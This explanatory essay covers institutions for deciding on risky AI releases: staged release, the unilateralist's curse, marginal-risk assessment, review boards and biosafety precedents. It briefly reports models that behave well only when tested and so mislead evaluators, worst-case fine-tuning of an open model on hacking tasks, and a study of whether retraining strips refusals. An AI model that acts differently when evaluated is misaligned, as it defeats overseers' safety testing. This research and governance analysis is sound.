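# Institutions and shared infrastructure for deciding when to release risky AI capabilities

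## What is a release decision, and why not leave it to each developer?

A release decision is a developer's choice of what to make available from an AI system, to whom, when and on what conditions. A developer can release a model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which let anyone with the hardware run the model), offer access through a website or programming interface, share code or data, or publish only a paper describing the method. Most developers make this decision themselves. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of open-weight AI in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, found no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release an advanced model openly.

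Since at least 2019, researchers have proposed that shared institutions do part of this work, for two main reasons. First, judging how others might misuse a model takes time and knowledge that its developers often lack. Second, when many groups can each release the same dangerous capability, the most optimistic group can release it even if all the others choose not to. Defenders of openness reply that outsiders find flaws that developers miss, and that most individual releases add little to existing dangers.

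### The parts of the decision

In *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, a paper on software that fabricates audio, video, images and text, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) objected to treating release as a yes-or-no question. They split the decision into what to release (content), to whom (distribution) and when (timing). For example, a laboratory that has trained a model to clone a person's voice could limit content by publishing the paper but not the model. It could limit distribution by giving the model only to research applicants it approves one by one. It could also delay release until an outside event, such as another group publicising the same technique.

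A fourth choice is how users reach the model. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described six levels of release: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's own servers, reachable through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open with all components. Staged release fits this scale less well because it concerns timing. If the voice laboratory hosts its model, users send text and receive audio, and the laboratory can cut off anyone who abuses it. It can't do this once it publishes the weights. Developers may also be unable to keep to their release plans. In 2022 the company Stability AI offered hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

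The best-known early attempt to use these choices deliberately is OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media, so it released four versions in order of size, from 124 million parameters in February 2019 to 1.5 billion in November, with the two middle sizes in May and August. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what the company did during those nine months. It gave four research institutions early access to study misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text, and it watched online forums for signs of abuse. On public forums it found people discussing misuse, mostly people with little technical skill, but no direct misuse. It conceded that it could not see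 what states or sophisticated criminals were doing. This record doesn't show whether the delay worked or the model was never very dangerous.

Others did not have to follow OpenAI's release schedule. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, replicated GPT-2, announced that he would publish his version, and changed his mind after talking with researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model in August 2019, three months before OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, partly to show that it could be done.

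Developers still stage releases, though the steps have changed. GPT-2 was released one model size at a time. With GLM-5.3, the Chinese developer Z.AI instead staged who could use the model and how. Citing dual-use risks, it first let vetted security partners examine the model, then widened access and opened an API, and published the weights last, after safety evaluations. This account comes from *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI co-wrote.

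### Why the judgement is hard to make alone

Ovadya and Whittlestone describe several stages that a new capability goes through before it does harm. People with bad intentions must first learn of it and believe that it would help them. Then they need the skills and tools to turn it into something usable, and finally they must find it worthwhile enough to keep using. They call this progression the access ratchet, because wider access can rarely be undone. For example, people with technical skill could generate fairly good synthetic faces for well over a year before websites appeared that gave anyone a photorealistic one instantly. These images were useful to the existing business of creating fake accounts, whose operators had often used photographs of real people that a reverse image search could expose. By contrast, Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expression in live video,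 had existed for three years without becoming a product that ordinary people could use. The lack of misuse so far is therefore little evidence of how dangerous a technique is, unless one also knows how far along the ratchet it is.

Even a careful laboratory will have trouble deciding what to hold back. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a composition problem, in which two pieces of research that are harmless on their own can combine into something harmful. Suppose one group publishes a voice cloner for people who have lost their speech, and another publishes software for dubbing films that matches lip movements to a new soundtrack. Someone could use the two together to forge a politician's speech, but a reviewer who looked at either one alone would have had no reason to object.

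In the slow drip problem, a capability becomes dangerous through a series of advances, each too small to seem like the place to stop. For example, the first voice-cloning method might need an hour of recordings, the next ten minutes, and a later one ten seconds. The last method would work on anyone who has recorded a voicemail greeting, even though no single paper stood out as the dangerous one.

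The conflation problem is that a field's legitimate goal may itself be a capability that people can use to cause harm. Ovadya and Whittlestone give the example of a system that holds convincing conversations, which can be used both to support people and to manipulate them at scale.

Composition and slow drip call for a view across many laboratories' work, which is something a shared body could have and a single laboratory mostly does not. Conflation is different. If the useful thing and the harmful thing are the same thing, no reviewer can separate them, and what remains is a choice about who gets it and how soon. (Ovadya and Whittlestone add a further difficulty, that of developers who decline to cooperate at all.)

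They concluded that good release practice would be onerous and error-prone for researchers working alone, and that funders should pay for institutions to carry it. Researchers who received requests for a model were then checking the applicants themselves, often, as the paper puts it, by "error-prone ad-hoc Googling". Ovadya and Whittlestone wanted experts who would assess a project's likely effects at the researchers' request, a shared system for vetting people who seek access, and standing procedures for work already known to be risky. They expected such procedures to open up some research, since organisations were already withholding results on their own. Their proposal has six components:

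- release options, the menu of what can go out, when and to whom;
- a release rubric, meaning guidelines on which option suits which kind of case;
- rubric processes, by which someone applies the guidelines to a particular case;
- release coordination, which settles who decides and who gets access;
- release training, through which researchers learn the norms and procedures;
- release process entities, the organisations that manage all of this.

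Ovadya and Whittlestone discuss only the release options in detail. They drew the other components from biosafety, computer security and the ethical review of research on human subjects, and they say they did not check how well the practices work in those fields. Later papers have developed individual components. For example, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested a neutral "staged release board" to help choose who receives early access.

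OpenAI's experience with GPT-2 supports the complaint that the work is onerous, and OpenAI had more staff and lawyers than most. Solaiman and colleagues reported that every partnership took extensive negotiation and that no standard agreement emerged. They suggested vetting partners once for access to several models. They also mostly could not find out how far other groups had got in replicating GPT-2, although the effect of OpenAI's decision depended on it.

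### The unilateralist's curse

The second reason for shared decisions applies even if every developer is an expert. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several agents who want only the common good, any of whom can take some action alone. Each agent estimates the action's value, with some honest error, and acts if its estimate is positive. If the true value *V* is negative, each agent wrongly sees a positive value with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*), where *F* is the cumulative distribution function of the errors. With independent errors, the probability that at least one of *N* agents makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which grows towards 1 as *N* increases. The highest estimate determines whether the action is taken, even if the average estimate is sound. This resembles the winner's curse in auctions,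 in which the bidder who most overrates the goods wins them and pays too much.

Suppose five groups hold the same dangerous model, and each independently has a 10% chance of misjudging it as safe to release. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so if any group can release the model alone, the chance of release is 41%. If release requires a majority, at least three groups must err, and the chance falls to 0.86% (10 × 0.1^3 × 0.9^2 = 0.0081 for exactly three, plus 0.00045 for exactly four and 0.00001 for all five).

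The same calculation applies to the opposite mistake, in which groups judge a beneficial release to be dangerous. The table covers both mistakes, and its last column assumes that groups lean heavily towards caution.

| Rule for five groups | Dangerous release goes ahead (each errs with probability 0.1) | Good release blocked (each errs with probability 0.1) | Good release blocked (each errs with probability 0.4) |
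|---|---|---|---|
| Any one may release | 41% | 0.001% | 1% |
| One named group decides | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| A majority must agree | 0.86% | 0.86% | 32% |
| All must agree | 0.001% | 41% | 92% |

Handing the decision to one arbitrarily chosen group cuts the chance of a dangerous release from 41% to 10% (second row), even though that group judges no better than the others. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly norm under which the tallest person decides. A review body can therefore help without being wiser than the developers, provided that they defer to it.

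The majority's figure is more fragile because it depends on errors being at least partly independent. Suppose that half the time all five groups rely on the same test and reach the same verdict, which is wrong one time in ten, and that otherwise they judge separately. The majority now lets a dangerous release through with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.0086, or 5.4%, more than six times as often as before. The chance that at least one group releases it falls to about 25%, because groups that share a verdict have fewer separate chances to make a mistake. If the groups always share a verdict, both rules fail 10% of the time, so voting doesn't help. Shared error is a realistic worry. Tse and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and a model that behaves well only when tested could mislead every evaluator at once.

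The right-hand side of the table shows how often group decisions block good releases. A majority rule blocks fewer than one in a hundred when members err equally in both directions, but nearly a third when members are cautious. A unanimity rule reverses the curse, because a single pessimist can block what everyone else rightly favours. Bostrom and colleagues cite vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. A release board that gave each member a veto would have the same problem.

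Each developer could in principle correct for the curse without a board, by asking what the release is worth if its own estimate is the most favourable of all. In one version of the model, where true values and errors both follow a standard normal distribution, two agents should each act only when their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four agents only when it exceeds 1. The forum post *rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* likewise warns against assuming that the curse afflicts every agent. But to make the correction, a developer must know roughly how many others could make the same release, which OpenAI could not find out in 2019.

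A harder objection is that acting alone against the judgment of one's peers has sometimes turned out well. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the war in Vietnam was going, and most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against him. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now call progress began with mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its reply on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that past societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse moved them closer to the right amount. Whether AI developers today are too timid or too eager is an empirical question. But the Bostrom model leaves out self-interest. A company that earns money or reputation from a release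 has a reason to overrate it, and trying to estimate honestly doesn't remove that reason.

### Openness and marginal risk

There is a strong case that releasing model weights openly does real good, so a rule that blocks good releases could do real damage. Researchers who have the weights can look inside a model, repeat the developer's experiments and test the developer's claims. Some research on how models reach their answers is impossible through an interface. Defenders of computer networks can run an open model on their own machines without sending confidential data to anyone else. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, add that open weights let more people decide what a model may say and reduce dependence on a few suppliers. They also note that outsiders need the training data to trace where a bias came from, and that releasing the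 weights alone does not provide it.

Kapoor and colleagues' main contribution is a six-step method for assessing marginal risk, which they argue is the risk that matters. It is the harm that an open model adds beyond what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already make possible. An analyst should identify the threat and who poses it, establish the existing risk, establish the existing defences, show what the open model adds, assess how easily new defences could counter the added risk, and state the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. The claims in those six studies might still be true, but the studies had not shown that open models increased the risk.

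The method does not always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users can tune an open image model to depict a particular person and the developer cannot stop them. They found low marginal risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities, but they were writing in February 2024 and assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. By 2026, Z.AI thought it prudent to have security partners examine GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights.

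OpenAI applied the idea in 2025 to gpt-oss, an open-weight model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2026) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, for instance by training it further on hacking exercises. The modified model was still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level. Compared with other open models, it added at most slightly to biological capability. They tested those other models without similar modifications, so the comparison, if anything, overstated what gpt-oss added. They judged the net new harm to be limited.

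This is a far better basis for a release than intuition. But Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* pointed out that OpenAI made this judgement without external oversight, while the field was still changing. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability and presented no comparable evaluations.

The weakness of marginal risk as a rule for releases is that its baseline can move. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a broad consensus that marginal risk is the right measure for openness, but *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found developers inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with the world before modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. The difference between these baselines becomes large over time. If each of 20 successive releases adds 2% to the risk left by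 its predecessors, every developer can truthfully report a small increase while the total rises by 49%. This is the slow drip problem again, within the safety assessment itself. A polemical LessWrong post, *marginal risk is bs*, observes that a developer can pass any such test by taking smaller steps.

A fixed baseline would stop the drift, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that fixed standards could handicap a developer whose rivals proceed with weaker safeguards. It also acknowledges that moving standards invite "risk creep". Some companies already have moving standards in their policies. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, these provisions let a company lower its safeguards once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones, even though outsiders can seldom measure a competitor's model accurately. One careless release could therefore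 loosen safeguards at many companies.

None of this shows that a given open release is a mistake. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, in *when is it important that open weight models aren't released*, guesses that open models able to give amateurs significant help in causing harm would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, but also thinks that such models could speed up safety research and so reduce the larger danger of AI systems escaping human control. The figure is one person's guess, but whoever decides on a release does have to weigh its harms against what is lost by withholding it. Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework can neither do that weighing nor coordinate developers.

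Marginal risk and the unilateralist's curse together create a need for coordination. When developers measure the risk of a release against whatever is already available, a mistaken release by the most optimistic group becomes part of everyone else's baseline. A second release of the same dangerous capability then looks almost harmless because the first has already happened. A developer can instead measure risk against what was available on a fixed date, but it cannot make its competitors use the same date.

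## How would an independent review board for AI releases work?

A board that reviewed releases from several developers could hold them all to one standard, which no developer can do alone. *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) proposed a review board for foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many uses. Developers' release policies differed widely at the time. Meta favoured broadly open release, OpenAI gave the public access only through a programming interface, and Google and DeepMind had published only papers about their largest models. Liang and colleagues hoped the board would gradually build shared norms by deciding individual requests, much as courts build case law, though they did not expect everyone to agree on one policy.

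### One request, from call to release

The process has five steps. Suppose a company sells access to a language model but keeps the weights to itself. It first posts a call for proposals that lists the models on offer and the research it thinks most urgent.

A university researcher responds with a proposal of two or three pages. She wants to know whether a little extra training would make the model stop refusing to help with hacking. She asks for the weights and a computing budget, reports her results on a smaller model, and says she will limit the risk by publishing her measurements but not the retrained model.

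In the third step, the board's chairs assign the proposal to at least three reviewers, one of whom is the developer. The reviewers judge its scientific merit, its importance and the strength of its plan for managing harm, and they can ask the researcher questions. A security specialist asks the researcher whether she needs her own copy of the weights. The researcher agrees to work on machines the company controls, and the chairs recommend approval.

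The company then decides whether to approve, reject or defer the request. It doesn't have to follow the board's recommendation, but the wider community will be able to see if it departs from it. If the company approves the request, the fifth step is to give her the agreed access. If she had also sent the proposal to a second company, she would have linked the two submissions so that the companies' reviewers could coordinate.

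The 2022 plan covers only researchers' access. Liang and colleagues left product launches and trials with users out of scope, so the developer could release the same model to the public without consulting the board. A board for general releases would also have to change the developer's role. Under the plan, the researcher applies for access, and the developer is both a reviewer and the final judge. In a general release, the developer would be the applicant and would have a commercial interest in approval.

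Liang and colleagues say that everyone involved, including board members, needs strong incentives to take part, but they describe benefits only for developers, researchers and the public. It is unclear whether anyone ever set the board up.

### Advice, published dissent and veto

A board's power depends mostly on what happens when the developer disagrees with it. If the board can only advise, the developer can release the model anyway. An advisory board needs no law and little in the way of contracts beyond a confidentiality agreement that lets its members see an unreleased model. It relies on developers being used to asking for advice and finding it awkward not to. They can also stop asking, or ask too late for the answer to make a difference.

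A board that can publish its dissent needs a firmer contract. Outsiders who review an unreleased model have usually agreed to keep it confidential, so the contract must say in advance what they may publish, how soon, and whether the developer can remove anything. Timing matters most for open weights, which cannot be recalled if the dissent appears after their release. Liang and colleagues chose this middle option but do not say what would oblige a reluctant developer to reveal the disagreement.

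A review board can veto a release only if it has control over something the developer needs. A statute could make the board's approval a condition of release. A funder, cloud provider or business partner could put the same condition in a contract for money or computing power. A company can also bind itself through its own governance. About a year after the launch of ChatGPT, ThePrint reported that OpenAI's executives would decide on deployments with help from an advisory group, and that its board of directors could reverse their decisions. However, directors are insiders who are also responsible for the company's commercial success.

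Giving every member a veto creates the unanimity problem described earlier. If the members are rival companies, they would also be deciding when a competitor's product reaches the market, which could conflict with competition law.

### Stanford's review of research grants

Stanford University has tested a board with leverage over grants, though not over releases. Ethics boards for human-subject research consider risks to the people taking part in a study, and they often decline to review AI projects that have no participants. In 2020 a group at Stanford set up the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) to cover risks to everyone else. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the board's first year.

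Applicants to a large AI funding programme attach a statement to their proposal describing the risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, and the design choices that will reduce them. The funder selects proposals on merit and passes them to the Ethics and Society Review (ESR). At least two panellists read each proposal, one from the project's own field and one with a complementary background, and each rates their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying cases. The funder releases no money until the review is complete, but it still makes the final decision.

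That year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It sent back all six of the large ones and ten of the 35 small "seed" grants (29%), three of them more than once. It eventually supported all 41, so its effect must have come from changes researchers made during review, and some of those were modest. One team wanted to build sensors that detect stress at work, and the panel asked how the design would stop employers and repressive governments from using them for surveillance. The team's answer dealt mainly with protecting its data. The panel eventually accepted the team's promise to explain the system's privacy features in every paper.

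Other projects changed more. A team building AI tutors committed to designing them for classrooms with a teacher present, after panellists asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace staff. The evaluators interviewed 16 researchers. Four could name a concrete change they had made, and one of those four was considering rebuilding the whole project around privacy. Six others expected the review to influence early-stage work.

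In a survey answered by researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects, 58% said the review had influenced their design. Stanford CASBS, the research centre that hosts a page on the ESR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%, which is wide because so few researchers replied. Bernstein and colleagues, who built the ESR, also ran the evaluation, but they used interviewers from outside the ESR's faculty. They acknowledge that they had no measure of researchers' earlier views, and that a few people had applied to the programme because it included the review. In 26 of the 35 seed proposals, the panel raised risks that the researchers had not mentioned, which is less subjective evidence that it added something.

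By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million, from over 250 researchers, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI. Deliberate misuse came up as a risk in 61% of the institute's projects. In one case, researchers planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realised from examples in the ESR's form that someone could use it to find poisons. They offered to publicise the tool's proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel pressed them to do more. After consulting policymakers, companies and other scientists, the researchers concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate and returned to the ESR for help, so the ESR wrote a framework for misuse of AI in biomedicine. This is close to the help that laboratories lack, as described in the first section, and the researchers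 received it before the tool existed.

### Ethics review at a large conference

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS reviews the ethics of research when it is ready to publish. Technical reviewers flag papers that worry them, and separate ethics reviewers assess those papers and suggest remedies, which can include limits on distributing data or code. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) lists as an advantage that only the ethics reviewers need thorough training in ethics. The drawback is that they see only the papers that technical reviewers flag.

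In the first year, 2020, ethics reviewers examined 13 papers that had already done well on technical grounds. The conference rejected four of them for ethical reasons, according to an account reproduced on the blog Computational Complexity (2021). The next year it sent every flagged paper to ethics review, however weak, and described the process as educational. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, report 265 flagged papers out of 9,122. The organisers rejected one from the main track on ethical grounds and accepted eight on condition that the authors made changes, which all eight did. (They also rejected a paper from the separate datasets track, partly for ethical reasons.)

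Ethics review blocked or set conditions on roughly one in five of the flagged papers that were otherwise good enough to accept. It rejected only one of the 265 flagged papers, but most of them would have been rejected anyway, and about 42 were accepted.

The organisers' yearly figures show that the workload has grown since. The last column of the table is calculated by assuming two reviews per flagged paper, which was the aim in 2021.

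| Year | Papers flagged | Share of submissions | Ethics reviewers | Reviews per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 265 | 2.9% | 105 | 5.0 |
| 2022 | 474 | 4.4% | 128 | 7.4 |
| 2023 | 502 | 3.8% | 396 | 2.5 |
| 2024 | 958 | 5.5% | 377 | 5.1 |

The figures for flagged papers in 2022 and 2023 come from NeurIPS (2023), and those for 2024 from NeurIPS (2024). *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier count of 500 flagged papers for 2022. By 2025 the conference had 641 ethics reviewers for 21,575 submissions (NeurIPS, 2025).

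Finding enough reviewers has proved easier than choosing the right papers to review. In a 2021 experiment, two committees each assessed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of fewer than one, so the flags weren't purely random, but whether a paper received ethics review depended largely on who read it. The ethics reviewers also disagreed in about a quarter of the cases that two of them read, with one seeing an ethical issue and the other seeing none.

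Reviewers still made both kinds of error in 2022. Luccioni and colleagues found no apparent problem in 103 of the 419 main-track papers that reviewers had flagged, while a search for terms such as "facial recognition" turned up troubling papers that nobody had flagged. At the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs conferences on language technology, ethics chairs sort the flagged papers before any full review. ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) describe 391 flagged papers, of which 75 needed a full review and four received a recommendation to reject.

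A release board would need a more dependable trigger for review than someone's concern, such as a test score above which review is automatic. It would also need written criteria for what counts as a problem. Reviewers should judge independently, but if they apply different standards, a developer's result depends on which reviewers it is assigned, and giving each reviewer a veto would make that worse.

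### Members, secrecy and time

Liang and colleagues want a board that understands the technology, represents the wider community and has the public's trust. These aims conflict. The researchers warn that a board dominated by developers would not deserve trust, and that one without developers could lose touch with reality. Much of the expertise is inside companies. For example, the two people chairing the NeurIPS ethics review in 2026 work at Microsoft Research and Intel. The board could let a model's developer supply evidence and answer questions but not vote on the release. It could also require the developer's direct competitors to recuse themselves, since they gain from delay.

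People hesitate to criticise colleagues even when no money is at stake, so the ESR keeps its panellists' first comments anonymous. Its chairs handle the correspondence after that.

Liang and colleagues favour openness unless there is a compelling reason against it. NeurIPS is more guarded. It does not publicly label flagged papers, and it lets authors decide whether to publish the ethics reviews of their accepted papers. A release board would also face what Ovadya and Whittlestone call an attention hazard, which means that drawing attention to a harmful idea can give it to people who had not thought of it. Announcing exactly which attack a model makes easier would create this hazard. The board could instead publish its verdict and the general type of risk, and withhold the details until the developer had fixed the problem.

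A release board would also need time to test the model, or at least to check someone else's tests, while the developer waited to launch. For comparison, NeurIPS (2026) asks each ethics reviewer to read up to five finished papers in a main period of two weeks, with about three more weeks for urgent cases.

Ethics boards for human-subject research save time by sorting proposals into those that are exempt, those that get a quick look and those that need full review. A release board could do the same, keeping full review for models that exceed a set level of capability. It would also need a deadline and a rule for what happens if it misses one. If a missed deadline meant approval, a developer could get a model released by waiting out an overloaded board, but if it meant the release was blocked, a backlog alone could stop a model from being released.

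Handling more proposals is a separate problem. David Magnus, one of the ESR's founders, said in *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts* (Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences) that the biggest challenge was scaling up from 35 or 40 proposals. The ESR's later total averages a little over 30 proposals a year, so it has not yet had to scale up.

### Expert review on request

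Expert assessments, which Ovadya and Whittlestone proposed, would be a lighter option than a board. A service would maintain a list of suitable experts and connect researchers with them on request, but the researcher would still decide what to release. They suggest the experts could be paid but don't elaborate. In the hacking example, the researcher could have a security specialist read her plan before she applied to anyone, with no board and no call for proposals.

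This would suit a small group that wants help but has no one in-house to ask. It needs only a list of experts, a coordinator and perhaps a budget for fees. If the developer pays the expert directly, the expert has a reason to please the developer, as hired auditors do, so it would be safer for a funder to pay.

The service would miss anyone who doesn't ask for a review, and the ESR survey gives some idea of how many people that might be. Among researchers whose proposals passed without being sent back, 37% said they would go through the process again only if they had to. All of those whose proposals the panel sent back said they would do it again voluntarily, which suggests that some researchers don't know they want a review until they have had one.

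### When a release is worth a lot of money

The main objection to an advisory board is that developers will ignore its advice when a launch is worth billions. The joint Deployment Safety Board of Microsoft and OpenAI, the best-documented board shared between companies, gives this objection some support. Microsoft has described the board's procedures, which date from 2021. The two companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or later deployment, and used the process on several models, including GPT-4.

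The New Yorker later reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a summary of the investigation by the Indian outlet Madhyamam. This is a single episode, reported second-hand. If the account is accurate, even a board made up of the two companies with the most at stake could not make one of them wait for its clearance.

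Defenders of advisory boards can reply that many release decisions are not like this. Developers are often unsure, and want a reviewer to point out a risk they missed or a safer way to get the same benefit. Liang and colleagues expect deliberation to change some developers' minds in this way, and the ESR's record makes that believable.

They can also point out that the joint board lacked the public disclosure that Liang and colleagues built into theirs. The New Yorker's reporters relied on more than 100 interviews and internal documents, which suggests that the board had no routine way of making a disagreement public. If Microsoft had known that going ahead would be announced the same week, it would have had to weigh how customers, governments and the press would react.

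The first reply is sound but does not address the cases the objection is about. The second does, though it depends on outsiders being willing to act on what they learn. The Stanford and NeurIPS reviews cannot settle the matter, because in both, someone other than the person under review makes the final decision. Stanford's ESR advises a funder about a researcher, and the NeurIPS ethics reviewers advise a conference about an author, whereas the board in the 2022 plan would advise the developer about access to its own model. The two reviews are therefore better evidence for a board that advises whoever controls the developer's money, computing power or legal permission to release.

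## What have review bodies achieved in biology and medicine?

Committees have advised the US government on hazardous biology since 1974. Their power has mostly come from research grants, because scientists who ignore the rules can lose public money. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review also relies on control of funding, for a few dozen AI projects a year, but biologists have worked under this kind of condition for half a century. Medicine also has a long record of review, by the local ethics boards that approve research on people.

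### Recombinant DNA

By 1973 biologists could cut DNA from different species, join the pieces and grow the resulting recombinant DNA in bacteria. Many used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, and microbiologists feared that a modified strain might escape from a laboratory and make people ill. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues to put off the riskiest experiments until someone had assessed the dangers. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) reports that scientists observed the pause while they waited for rules, though no US law required it.

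In February 1975, 153 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause. Twenty were journalists and lawyers, and the rest were molecular biologists. At first they could not agree on which experiments were hazardous, and some feared that calling any experiment dangerous would make the pause permanent. Berg later recalled that the debate changed when someone suggested grading experiments by risk and matching the precautions to the grade.

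The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg and four colleagues, describes four grades of containment. At the lowest, researchers wear laboratory coats and do not eat at the bench. At the highest, they work behind airlocks, shower on leaving, and filter or burn the exhaust air. The two upper grades also require bacteria or viruses that can barely multiply outside a laboratory. The participants agreed to defer a few kinds of experiment because no existing laboratory could contain them safely. They expected some of their estimates to be wrong, so they asked for the strictest precautions at first and regular reassessment afterwards. They considered only accidents, not the use of the technique for weapons.

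In 1974, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, formed a Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which later turned the Asilomar principles into rules. Many scientists thought the committee's summer 1975 draft was too lax, and 48 biologists signed a letter of protest. The committee tightened the draft in December, and NIH issued the guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after Berg's letter.

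NIH had no statutory power to regulate. It could bind only its own staff and the holders of its grants and contracts, and it relied on committees at each university to check compliance. But its guidelines reached much further. *Innovation in biosafety oversight* explains that an institution that takes federal money for recombinant DNA research must follow the guidelines in all such research, including projects with other funding. The health secretary, Joseph Califano, also told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to announce that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their developers had followed the guidelines. This gave drug companies a strong reason to comply even if they never applied for a grant.

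Compliance was expensive. Berg had already spent tens of thousands of dollars adapting his laboratory and would have had to spend more to do some of the experiments he wanted. Laboratories with the highest containment level were so scarce and costly that researchers could not do the riskiest work for some time.

The rules then loosened, as the Asilomar participants had hoped. Scientists held further safety workshops in 1977 and 1978 and generally concluded that the worst fears would not come true. Experiments had resumed without any reported escapes, and researchers had bred strains that could not survive outside a laboratory. NIH moved experiments into lower-risk categories, exempted some from review and left more decisions to local committees.

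The committee's clearest success was that it began with strict rules and relaxed them when the evidence allowed. Critics of AI regulation often doubt that any regulator will do this. It is much less clear whether the rules prevented an accident. The good safety record might be due to careful containment, or the experiments might never have been very dangerous. It is similarly unclear whether OpenAI's slow release of GPT-2 prevented any harm.

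### How the committee's role ended

Once laboratory work looked safe, the committee began reviewing trials that put genes into people. A researcher's memoir, *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies*, describes the first such review. The committee split in 1988, and in October the NIH director refused to act on a divided vote. The researchers supplied more data, and in December the committee approved the trial by 13 votes to none, with one abstention. The activist Jeremy Rifkin then sued, claiming the review had been inadequate. The first patient was treated in May 1989, seven months after the director's ruling. The director's demand for near-unanimity accounted for less than two months of that delay, and the lawsuit for much of the rest.

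*How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* (Finch and Gostin, 2026) describes how the committee's role shrank as gene therapy became routine. From 1995, NIH and the FDA jointly decided which trials the committee should see. In 2016, on the advice of an outside panel that Gostin had chaired, NIH limited the committee's reviews mainly to trials with an unknown risk, a delivery method whose toxic effects were poorly understood, or earlier data from a laboratory model of unknown value. Only about 1% of trials then needed its review. In 2019, NIH stopped sending it trials, leaving them to the FDA and local boards.

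A successor committee discussed emerging technologies but did not review individual trials. In May 2025 its members learned that the government was closing it to improve efficiency, and it last met that September. NIH promised "alternative avenues" for public discussion but did not make clear what they would be. Narrowing the first committee's role followed decades of evidence about gene therapy, but closing its successor had no such basis because it examined technologies that were still new.

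The guidelines are still in force, though both committees are gone. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards and removes "red tape" for low-risk research. Instead of filing their biosafety committee's membership every year, universities would promise in writing to comply, and NIH would have to approve that promise every four years (NIH, 2026). The public can comment until 19 October 2026.

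### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* on how the bird flu virus H5N1 might come to spread between mammals. The virus had killed more than half of the few people with confirmed infections but did not spread between people. The US government had funded both projects, and officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the manuscripts. The board could only make recommendations and had no legal authority over publication (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

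The board examined the papers in October and made its advice public in December, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. It had concluded that publishing everything would do more harm than good. It wanted the journals to publish the findings without the methods, and certain authorised researchers to receive the full details.

The World Health Organization met to discuss the papers in Geneva in February 2012. Afterwards 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication. Within days the United States asked the board to look at revised manuscripts, which contained more information about how the altered viruses spread. In March the board reversed its advice, voting unanimously to recommend publishing one paper in full and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the other. *Nature* published its paper on 2 May, about seven months after the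 review began, and *Science* published the other later that year.

If the board had required unanimity, it could not have recommended publishing the second paper in full, and a single member who favoured openness could have blocked its original advice to withhold details.

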